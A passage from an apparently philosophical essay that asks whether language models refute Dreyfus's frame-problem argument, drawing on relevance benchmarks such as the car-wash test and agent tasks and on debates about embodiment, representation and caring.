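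For an input of a given length, each step therefore takes the same amount of computation whether the relevant fact is obvious or obscure, and ends with the network producing a token. Fodor's question of when to stop considering more facts doesn't arise within a step, but it does arise across steps, since many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model can spend more steps on a harder problem, and it has to learn when to stop reasoning and answer.

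### What the model still cannot take into account

Attention can weigh only what is in the input, and every model has a maximum input length, called its context length. Some models accept a million tokens or more, which is enough for all of *War and Peace*, but a company's files or a full record of a person's past may be far longer. Long inputs also take a lot of computation. Ordinary attention computes a score between each token and every earlier one, so doubling the text means about four times as many scores.

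When the material does not all fit in the model's context window, either a person or the model has to select what to include. A person who pastes in the documents that seem to matter has already done part of the selecting. If the model searches for documents itself, it has to generate the right search terms, as someone had to think of "banana" and "mandolin", and it may never retrieve a document that it had no reason to look for.

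Training data also has gaps, because writers leave out what they take to be obvious and what they cannot put into words, such as how a rope feels just before it slips. They also omit details they don't care about, which qualifies Rothschild's point about the stolen bicycle, since one of those details may matter to somebody else. Millière and Buckner describe a related worry among sceptics, that models do well on problems similar to those in their training but are much less reliable on others.

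The world can also change after training. In 1992 Dreyfus gave the example of the 1973 oil crisis, when the oil-exporting countries suddenly changed the conditions under which everyone else made decisions. A network trained on earlier data would have kept giving outdated answers, and at first even its trainers might not have known the right ones. A language model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so information about such a change can reach it only through its input. If the input includes the news, the model still has to identify which of the things it learned in training no longer hold.

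## How well do language models tell relevant from irrelevant facts?

A language model can misjudge relevance by using a fact that has no bearing on the question, or by overlooking one that does, often because nobody has mentioned it. Dennett's robots made both errors. R1 overlooked the bomb on its wagon, and R1D1 was still deducing irrelevant consequences when the bomb went off. The frame problem concerns overlooked facts at least as much as irrelevant ones, since much of what matters in an everyday situation is too obvious for anyone to state.

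It is easier to study how models handle irrelevant facts than whether they overlook relevant ones. To test the effect of irrelevant facts, researchers take a problem with a known answer, add a distractor (a statement with no bearing on the answer), and count the extra mistakes. To study overlooked facts, they have to write a question whose answer depends on an unstated fact, and then show that a sensible person would think of that fact.

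### Smaller kiwis

In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added plausible but irrelevant sentences to school maths problems, and the best models of the time made many more mistakes, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) recounts. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did something similar in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and that Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

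A milder explanation also fits. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them may have learned to use every number in a problem.

By 2026 irrelevant facts no longer lowered the strongest models' accuracy much, at least on neatly defined problems. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to twenty irrelevant rules to logic problems. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 96.4 per cent, but without that reasoning it fell from 68.1 to 54.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than one point. To check whether the extra length alone did the harm, the researchers added 600 tokens of filler to the problems for a smaller model. Its accuracy fell by only about one point, so the harm came from rules that looked usable.

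Even some small models are now good at ignoring irrelevant facts. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models with published weights on problems that took four steps to solve. Most stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and several made no mistakes with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, dropped to 65 per cent accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, so long reasoning does not always help.

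Irrelevant facts still cause larger losses on less familiar problems. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to maths problems in Bengali, and even reasoning models with published weights lost 14 to 20 points. The most harmful distractors were about people or things related to the one in the question, as when a problem about a girl's marbles also mentions her brother's. *Lost in the Noise* similarly found that distractors resembling the question made models reason for longer and answer less accurately.

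Long reasoning can give a distractor more influence. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared models that take both pictures and text with versions of the same models trained to reason. The reasoning versions mentioned irrelevant details of the pictures more often, and frequently treated those details as evidence for a wrong answer.

In all these experiments, the model is given every fact it needs to answer. A maths problem is a micro-world in this respect, so the experimenter can be certain that the size of a kiwi is irrelevant. A perfect score would show that a model can disregard irrelevant facts, but not that it can think of a relevant fact it wasn't given.

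### The way to the library

Oka (2025) set out to test the frame problem itself in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The model plays a city guide whose client wants to go to the library. The prompt gives ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in a square, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, trains are running late, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and the windows of a distant building have started to flash. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and then suggest a route. The prompt also includes a closed path near the café and the client's wish to take a train to a museum afterwards.

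Oka gave this task to thirteen models, one of them a compressed version of another, and ran each five times without showing it any examples. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including the selection of relevant information and the response to the new facts. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small models with published weights averaged between 0 and 28. Oka concluded that some of the larger models were beginning to give substantial answers to the frame problem.

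The test is too easy to support that conclusion. The models only have to sort ten facts listed in the prompt, whereas Dennett's robots had to find the right fact among everything they knew without examining it all. The models' training text also contains decades of discussion of the frame problem and many exercises in separating important from unimportant information. The city was new to them, but they could recognise what sort of answer the question called for.

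The scoring adds to the doubt. Oka hid the models' names from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still scored its own answers, and no human checked its scores. The prompt includes no map, so there is no best route to compare answers with. When GPT-4o acted as a guide, it sometimes ignored the flashing windows and sometimes took them into account, and it is hard to say which was right.

### Walking to the car wash

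A better test appeared on social media in February 2026. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They must drive because the car has to be there, a fact the question leaves out.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Only eleven correctly chose driving on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. In most of the wrong answers, the model explained that walking such a short distance saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, and then recommended walking.

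People did better than most of the models, but not as well as one might expect. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5 per cent chose driving to the car wash over walking, about the same as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. The people had little reason to think carefully, so the figure is better evidence of how they answer quick online questions than of how often they would make this mistake in real life.

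The models already had the information that a car wash needs a car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question twenty times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, it was always wrong. Details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised its score to 30 per cent. Spelling out the goal helped much more; the model scored 85 per cent when told to describe the situation and the task before answering.

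The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the model was right on all 100 tries when it received this instruction alone, but on at most 30 per cent of tries when the instruction was part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

### Changing one word

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or it may simply favour driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with a second question in which the unstated fact no longer matters. If the customer wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home, and a model that took the unstated fact into account the first time will change its answer.

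They first measured how strongly seven models with published weights preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking to the coffee shop should fade with distance, but distance should make no difference for the car wash. In every model, however, the two curves had nearly the same shape, with the car-wash curve shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For the car wash, six of the seven recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always recommended driving, but mainly because it had little preference for walking in the first place. The need for the car therefore had some influence on the models' answers, but a short enough distance could outweigh it.

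Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the obstacle that a couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair entered the test only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version. The table shows how often the people and some of the ten models chose the option that the unstated fact would require, such as driving.

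| | When the fact applied | When it did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

A perfect score would be 100 per cent in the left column and 0 in the right. Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked the unstated fact, but in almost a fifth of cases it acted as if the fact applied when it didn't. Claude would rank first on an ordinary test, which is scored only on the left column, but it came fourth on both columns together. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the people, and only slightly. The people's score is inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the people agreed.

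The models still had trouble with cases like the car wash, where something has to be present. When this unstated requirement applied, they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for other unstated facts. When someone wanted new tyres from a shop across the street, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

These pairs are the clearest evidence so far on unstated facts, because a model loses marks both for overlooking a fact and for applying it where it doesn't belong. They also cast doubt on simple remedies. Li and colleagues tried three instructions, such as listing the conditions that the goal requires, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, and the improvement was slight. Jo's instruction may likewise have made the model more likely to answer "drive".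 In the follow-up, all 100 correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there, which suggests that the model had taken this into account, but nobody asked it about the gift card.

The pairs have limits too. Asking a model to choose between two options suggests that something about the choice matters. The models also date from before autumn 2026, and some may have been trained on text about the original car-wash question.

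### When numbers hide the obvious

The two errors can occur together, because an irrelevant detail can lead a model to overlook an unstated fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests involving actions that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-powered car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 per cent of the time, and the worst passed 8.8 per cent. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

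Wu and colleagues revised the requests until they made models fail, so these scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. Every request was also impossible, so the test does not show how often a model would object to a sensible request. A short instruction to check feasibility greatly improved the scores, but this result is hard to interpret because the instruction might also lead models to see problems where there are none.

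They also argue that models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it. When they asked four models directly about the facts underlying their failures, the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. But they tested only failures in which the model had noticed the problem and complied anyway. The experiment does not show whether a model knew the fact when it noticed nothing, which happened in 29 to 60 per cent of all answers, depending on the model.

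### Easy questions asked many times

Newer models have improved on easy questions generally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, each based on one that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model counted as reliable on a group only if it answered each variant correctly on all four tries. The same five models were reliable on an average of 86 per cent of the groups.

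That standard would be hard for people as well. Human raters answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that more than one rater in four got wrong. The best models did better than the average rater on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the same questions repeatedly, but someone who made random errors at the same rate as the raters would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time.

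Few of the models' mistakes had much to do with relevance. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. In another 8 per cent, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Missing the change in an altered riddle means overlooking a relevant fact in plain view. Errors of this type made up less than 1 per cent of all the models' answers.

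That figure is only approximate, because a language model classified the errors. It also doesn't measure how well models judge relevance in general. Most of the questions test a single skill, such as counting or sorting, and only four of the 136 groups concern common sense about physical things.

### Unstated requirements

Relevance matters more when a model works as an agent, acting on its own through software, because it has to decide what to look up as well as how to use what it finds.

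*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests how well agents identify relevant facts on a simulated iPhone. In one task, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to connect the earbuds, but it should also notice that the phone sends different sound to each ear and that the volume is much higher on one side. Combining the two channels stops the podcast, so the agent then has to restart it. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find it all by checking the settings.

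Other tasks concern unwanted side effects. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't want to lose the only copy of a current project. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of 205 tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that one common fault in partly successful attempts was that the agent acted without first looking around.

Two experts had to agree that users would expect each unstated requirement, which makes the test fairer than a set of trick questions. But the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the score does not measure how often a current agent would disappoint a user.

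Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a more controlled design in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting who may open a folder, and made versions in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. They judged every run against the complete original instructions. When the rules were vague or missing, the share of runs that finished the task fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share that obeyed the rules fell by 73.0 points.

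Part of this apparent failure to see what matters comes from the scoring. An agent could not always have worked out the missing rule, and a new employee who had never heard of it might have broken it too. The agents' questions to the user are better evidence of whether they see what matters. An agent that has no idea there might be a rule has no reason to ask about it, and Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the agents' questions would have helped them finish more tasks but would have left most of the broken rules unaffected.

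### Knowing the facts and choosing the next step

A wrong action alone does not show whether an agent missed a fact or knew it and failed to use it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, using 19,663 moments from simulated household tasks, customer service and similar work. For each moment, they asked a model to choose the next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying and whether its last action had worked.

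GPT-6.1 chose a correct action 88.4 per cent of the time. In 85 per cent of its mistakes, it had answered every factual question correctly. The researchers also gave hints to JEV, a faster system that chooses without writing out any reasoning. In household tasks, telling it the next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts raised it by more than five. This suggests that a system can have the facts right without working out what they mean for the next step. The researchers caution that their questions may have left out a fact that mattered. They also gave the model a list of every possible action, so it never had to come up with one itself.

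Agents are also poor at checking the effects of what they do. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) described planning tasks in ordinary English and checked every step against a hidden formal model. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it could write out a whole plan at once. When models had to act step by step, the best result was 40 per cent, even though an agent could have worked out the whole plan first and then followed it. Agents changed things far more often than they checked the current state, and most failures came from attempting an action that was impossible at that point. They recognised unsolvable tasks less than 10 per cent of the time.

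These results are a poor guide to how the best current agents perform, since the four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and inexpensive. The tasks are also micro-worlds, because the description gives every rule and every effect of every action. So when the agents failed to look before acting, they failed to keep track of relevant changes even though they had been told what could change.

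### Paid work

Nobody has prepared such a list for longer and more open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each on about 21 per cent.

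Work like this tests relevance better than a puzzle does. A puzzle's author knows which fact is supposed to matter and usually writes a short question around it. A client's instructions leave out much of what a professional would take for granted, and what matters may change as the work goes on. An agent's early misjudgment can spoil everything that follows. The agent also has no well-known trick to recognise, as it may now have with the car wash. It has to match work that a professional delivered, so the test also compares it with people.

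But the score also depends on abilities other than judging relevance. An agent may understand what a client wants and still fail because it draws badly, can't operate a program or produces a damaged file. It may also succeed because the client has supplied the right material and described the result precisely. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year could therefore be due as much to better tools and technical skill as to better judgement of relevance.

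Researchers could separate these causes by using pairs of projects, as Li and colleagues did with short questions. In one version, an architect's client might mention in passing that his mother, who uses a wheelchair, will be moving in. In the other, she would live elsewhere. The plans should differ in door width and bathroom position, even if the client asked about neither. If an agent drew both sets of plans well but made them identical, a lack of drawing skill could not explain the failure.

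## Do language models refute Dreyfus's argument?

Dreyfus makes three claims about relevance: explicit rules and facts cannot capture it (claim A), no system of representations can (claim B), and only a being with a body, needs and a culture like ours can judge it as we do (claim C). Language models affect each claim differently, and a model can count against any of them without being perfect. The mistakes about car washes and unstated rules show that models judge relevance unreliably, but so do people, and Dreyfus argued that a program could hardly begin to judge it outside a micro-world.

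### Translating a duck

Translation was one of Dreyfus's examples in 1965, and researchers have since tried several methods on it. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, call the task of grasping context as people do "Dreyfus' Challenge". They consider how each method would handle two sentences: "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A translator into French has to decide whether the woman owns a duck or is lowering her head.

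A program with hand-written rules, such as SYSTRAN from the 1960s, finds two grammatical readings of the first sentence. It can't use the second sentence to choose between them, so it may write that he saw her bird. A program that works from stored translations does better if one of them is about ducking away from a football, but it joins the pieces into bad French. A statistical program uses counts of which words occur together in translated texts. In the paper's invented figures, when "football" appears nearby, the verb has a probability of 0.9 and the bird 0.1. A language model can use the whole passage.

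Translation therefore improved as researchers stopped writing rules for what a word means in each context, as one would expect if claim A is true. Centrone and colleagues conclude that neural networks address Dreyfus's challenge and that their success calls his critique into question, at least if one judges by behaviour alone. They add that current methods offer no plausible model of how a problem is understood as a whole. The success of neural networks is evidence against Dreyfus's pessimism about computers, but it supports his diagnosis of symbolic AI.

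### Does arithmetic count as rules?

A defender of symbolic AI can object that researchers never gave up rules, because a language model runs on a digital computer, which only carries out formal operations. If formal rules can't capture relevance, the model should fail.

Whether language models refute Dreyfus's argument depends on what kind of rule he meant. He was attacking programs like Newell and Simon's, whose rules specified what to do about things like cars and batteries. The rules in a transformer specify only arithmetic, and none of them refers to such things.

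Dreyfus's distinction between consulting a rule and behaving in a way that a law describes applies to language models. The computer follows rules for multiplication. But if a researcher summed up a model's behaviour as "near a ball, read 'duck' as a verb", that rule would describe the model without the model consulting it, just as an equation describes a planet's path without the planet solving it. Dreyfus held that a computer simulating a brain would be processing information about chemicals, not about tables and parties. By the same reasoning, a computer that multiplies weights isn't applying rules about relevance, even if the network picks out what is relevant.

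This defence saves claim A, but not everything in the 1972 book. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that a computer could reproduce human behaviour by processing data about the world. He thought this would take "an entirely new kind of theory", one that described each local context in general but non-physical terms, and he found no precedent for it in physics or linguistics. A language model learns from text rather than from the chemistry of a brain. Nobody can read its weights as a theory, but the model can do much of what Dreyfus thought would require one.

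Dreyfus also wrote that in a computer "every bit of data always has the same value", because the computer is not in a situation. In a transformer, the word "pen" starts with the same vector in every text but ends up with different ones depending on the context. He thought that a machine given an odd expression such as "The idea is in the pen" could only apply a rule or guess blindly, whereas people notice that the expression is odd and understand it anyway. Current language models routinely interpret slips, misspellings and jokes that break the rules correctly, although nobody has given them rules for doing so.

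Language models therefore don't refute claim A as a claim about explicit facts and rules, but they do refute Dreyfus's broader pessimism about digital computers. They don't prove claim A either. They show that another method works, but someone might still manage to write the knowledge down, perhaps by extracting readable rules from a trained network.

Some researchers combine learned networks with explicit rules. *What Can Computers Do Now?* (Schuering and Schmid, 2024) reassesses Dreyfus in light of these hybrid systems and concludes that they come closer to disproving him but have not yet done so. One of its examples is a voice assistant that answers "What is the traffic looking like?" using live data about nearby roads. Schuering and Schmid think this may show a degree of contextual awareness. But the assistant's designers decided in advance that a question about traffic calls for the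 user's location, so Dreyfus could explain the example as easily as he explains a micro-world.

Schuering and Schmid also write that hybrid systems display common sense and ethical reasoning in "an almost imposter-type way", because the systems predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. If a success can be discounted for that reason, no performance could refute Dreyfus, and his claim would be about what computers understand rather than what they can do.

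### Where the regress stops

Dreyfus supported claim A with the regress of contexts, in which a program needs a wider context to recognise each narrower one and so never gets started. He thought people avoid this because their skills let them respond to a situation without first identifying it.

A trained model seems to avoid the regress in much the same way. Like any computer, it starts from fixed reactions to fixed signals, but training has shaped how it responds to combinations of those signals, so it needs no further rule for choosing the context.

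Shakeri rejects this defence of neural networks, objecting that attention reduces context to distances between vectors, "*demanding* relevance through dot products rather than *caring* about it". This may be a good reason to deny that the model understands anything, but it does not bring back the regress. A calculation that ends doesn't require an endless series of contexts, whether or not the machine cares about the result. Shakeri accepts that the engineering works and asks what the machine is doing when it performs the task.

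The regress might still return when a model is given a context unlike those in its training data. Philosophers argued about a similar point in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One commenter wrote that language models only interpolate between cases they have seen and do not extrapolate beyond them, but thought that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation too.

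Another replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply to data with many dimensions. A new case can lie between the old ones only if it falls within their range on every dimension. If it has a 99 per cent chance of doing so on each dimension, independently of the others, it will nearly always fall within the range when there are two dimensions, but only about once in 23,000 times when there are a thousand. By this standard, almost everything a model does with new text is extrapolation.

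A language model in an unfamiliar context still gives an answer, though the answer may suit a more familiar context, as when models treated a trip to the car wash as a question about saving fuel. Such errors about relevance can be serious, but Dreyfus's argument implies that the program would search through wider and wider contexts without end and never reach an answer.

Another of Dreyfus's objections fits such errors better. He wrote that a machine without a rule for a new usage must first fail, then revise its rules once it receives the correct answer, so it would always trail people. A language model can't revise its weights during a conversation, but it can learn a new usage from its input. If a user explains that in her family "Tuesday" means any day when the bins go out, the model can use the word correctly. Dreyfus's objection still applies to changes that nobody has mentioned in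 the input.

### Are the vectors representations?

Dreyfus made claim B because he thought a representation always needs something else to determine whether it is relevant now. Language models count against the claim only if they use representations.

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Centrone and colleagues cite research that found grammatical structure in attention vectors, but a tree's rings also contain information about its age that the tree doesn't use. Better evidence comes from changing an internal state and checking whether the output changes to match. When researchers did this to intrusion heads, they restored the correct answer, so the model had evidently been using what those heads produced, although the experiment doesn't show exactly what each state represented. Researchers still debate whether models also keep track of the world a text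 describes, and a commenter on Leiter Reports lists studies on both sides.

If the vectors are representations, then in a story about a power cut, the vector for "candle" stands for a candle in a power cut. The network has already combined the word with its context, so no other process has to work out the significance of a neutral fact about candles. Claim B would therefore be false. Franceschini's robot had already shown that a machine can use representations without falling into the regress, but it only steered towards a light. To the extent that language models succeed, they avoid the regress in conversations about almost anything.

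If the vectors are not representations, this objection does not refute claim B. But then a digital computer has learned to pick out much of what is relevant without using representations, which is how Dreyfus thought people do it.

Dreyfus might have preferred the second description. Loyola Cortés (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión*, points out that changing one variable in such a network can affect the whole, which is close to what Dreyfus admired in Freeman's account of the rabbit's brain. But Dreyfus exempted Freeman's computer model from his argument because its numbers represented brain states. That reason doesn't apply to language models because, as Loyola Cortés explains, their designers are trying only to reproduce patterns in language, not to simulate a brain. It is therefore more natural to say that the models use representations and that claim B is false.

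### Intelligence without a body

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they looked for three increasingly demanding levels of evidence: adequate conversation, expert problem solving and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They found that the leading models had reached the first two, and noted that few people reach the third. They also denied that intelligence requires a body, and gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

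Hawking is a poor example. Will Conner pointed out in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) that Hawking had a body. He also had human needs and a human upbringing, so he met every condition in claim C. Conner added that people who think a body is necessary often care about feedback from the environment, not movement as such. Another commenter, Daniel Story, objected that the four researchers define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss tasks that need a body as human-centred.

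These are fair criticisms, but claim C could be false even if no machine had general intelligence. Dreyfus wrote that a machine would need our kind of body and motivations to learn to act intelligently in our world. The best models now match people on some tests of everyday relevance and complete some paid projects to a professional standard. They still fail at many other tests and projects, so their successes refute him only in part. But they do far more than he thought possible without a detailed model of a human body.

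Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), reply to Chen and his colleagues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they haven't seen before, but that doesn't show that they reason flexibly. The researchers also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a problem of relevance, because the weakness of the evidence bears on the verdict. The difference supports claim C only if the models' lack of a body explains it, which the experiment doesn't show.

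The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that good answers alone could never show that a machine is intelligent. He imagined a look-up table with a prepared answer to every possible input. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but only the people who made it would be intelligent. Maudlin accepts that such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so a language model can't be one. But a model might still owe its successes, to a lesser extent, to other people's judgement.

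### Borrowed relevance

Martin and Williams develop this idea from their account of Deep Blue. They call its stored games a "material sedimentation of human intelligence", since each game records the choices of skilled players who had learned from countless unrecorded games. They also describe the collection as an early large language model, written in chess notation. In their view, ChatGPT draws on human writing in a similar way, since people produce and select its training text and write its prompts. They therefore see it as the machine part of an "extended-mind cyborg", a combination of human and machine that can do what neither could do alone.

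A defender of claim C can use this to argue that the models succeed by relying on judgements of relevance that beings with bodies and needs left in their writing. Loyola Cortés adds that written language keeps something of the world it came from, but the model rearranges it without understanding it, and a human reader is needed to give the result its meaning.

The role of the reader's interpretation is easy to exaggerate now that models act as agents. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the file is gone whether or not anyone interprets what the agent wrote.

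If models borrow relevance from human writing, they should miss whatever people leave out of it. A commenter on Leiter Reports says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written decisions, but judges often have other reasons that they don't write down. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't help claim C. Law students have bodies, needs and a human culture, and they still decide cases differently from judges. Like the models, they lack experience as judges.

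People also learn from others what is relevant. A child learns from adults that guests bring presents to a birthday party, and a medical student learns from a textbook that a stiff neck with a fever may mean meningitis. When she later notices a patient's stiff neck, people credit her with the diagnosis, not the textbook. So a model's judgements could be its own even though it learned from human writing. To show that they aren't, a critic would have to find something that the doctor can do with what she has learned and the model can't.

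One possibility is the ability to judge a case that nobody has recorded. Deep Blue's stored games did not help with positions that nobody had played, but a language model can answer questions that are not in its training text. AlphaZero learned without human games, so a network does not have to learn what matters from people.

Mathematics is a harder test, because working out which known technique applies to an unsolved problem is also a judgement of relevance, and nobody has written down the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues play down AI's solutions to open problems because, as the mathematician Terence Tao observed, they came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques. Yet choosing which techniques to recombine requires this judgement, and AI has since solved much more famous problems than the ones they discussed. But chess and mathematics have clear standards of success,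 which a machine can use to correct itself. Everyday life often has no such standard, so a model depends more on what people have written and which answers they prefer.

A good doctor can also depart from the textbook when it doesn't fit her patient. Many models failed at something like this on the car wash question. But on the pairs of questions that differed by only a word or two, the best model changed its answers as reliably as people did. A model that only repeated what people usually say about carrying things home would have given the same answer for the couch and the lamp.

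*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) would not count any of this as the model's own judgement, because it holds that meaning and accountability belong only to the human side of a conversation, whatever the technology. It bases this claim on what it takes to participate in a language game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity, such as giving orders or telling jokes, in which words have their use. A lawyer who relies on a model's bad advice has to answer for it, and the model does not, but a person can make a judgement without being accountable for it. A small child who smells smoke and wakes her parents has picked out the fact that matters, although nobody would have blamed her for sleeping through it.

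The appeal to borrowed relevance therefore saves only a weaker version of claim C. Language models could learn about presents and grief only because beings with bodies had written about them. But Dreyfus thought the machine itself would need a simulated body like ours, and language models have learned a great deal about what is relevant to us without one. To test the weaker version, someone would have to train a machine to cope with everyday human life without using human writing or ratings. The success of language models is no evidence that such a machine would work.

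## Must something matter to a machine before it can judge relevance?

Some philosophers who side with Dreyfus grant that language models often pick out the right facts, but deny that the models are judging relevance. In their view, a fact can be relevant only to someone with something to gain or lose, and a language model has nothing to gain or lose. The argument has six steps:

1. A fact is relevant only in view of something that matters, such as a need, a goal or a concern.
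2. Things can matter only to a being for which they can go well or badly.
3. Nothing can go well or badly for a language model.
4. Nothing is therefore relevant to a language model.
5. A system to which nothing is relevant cannot judge what is relevant.
6. A language model therefore cannot judge what is relevant.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. A loose roof tile matters to people who walk beneath it and to the owner who may have to pay for an injury, but on a lifeless planet it would matter to nobody. Step 5 is much weaker because it moves from a claim about what is relevant to the model to a claim about what the model can recognise as relevant to people. Defenders of the argument have mostly worked on steps 2 and 3, and disagree about what it takes for something to matter.

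### Giving a damn

John Haugeland, the philosopher who named "good old-fashioned AI", wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, argues that this is still the trouble with language models.

Haugeland asked what it takes to understand an ordinary text and found four ways the sense of a part depends on a whole. A chess move makes sense only in light of the moves before it. Someone who reads that a person left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet" needs everyday knowledge to see that the coat was wet, not the tub. In a detective story, only the whole plot determines which earlier remarks were clues. The fourth whole is the reader's own life. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that "only such a being can read".

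Lemelin concedes that current models meet the first three conditions. ChatGPT answered that the raincoat was wet, not the bathtub, and explained that a wet bathtub would give no clear reason for leaving a coat there. But he thinks caring transforms the other three abilities rather than being one more that engineers could add, so a person and a model that give the same answer are exercising different abilities.

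On Haugeland's account, to give a damn is to be able to take responsibility. A biologist who cares about getting cell division right can't ignore a result that doesn't fit, and she may have to abandon the theory she built her career on. Haugeland borrowed Heidegger's talk of facing death to describe this, but by death Haugeland meant the collapse of a way of life that made sense of things, not the death of the body.

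Haugeland's condition may be right for understanding a novel, but it is too strict for judging relevance. A cat that sleeps through the radio and wakes at the sound of a tin-opener has picked out what matters to it, although it has no career or self-image to put at risk. The condition also does not obviously exclude machines for ever, since Haugeland wrote only that machines "at present" lack the personality that would let things matter to them.

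### Calculating without caring

Shakeri, who objected that attention computes relevance without caring about it, ties caring more closely to mortality. People know that their time is limited, so their choices are urgent. A program that learns by trial and error has in effect "infinite lives", because it can start again after each failed attempt. The mathematics gives distant rewards less weight than near ones, but only to keep the total reward finite.

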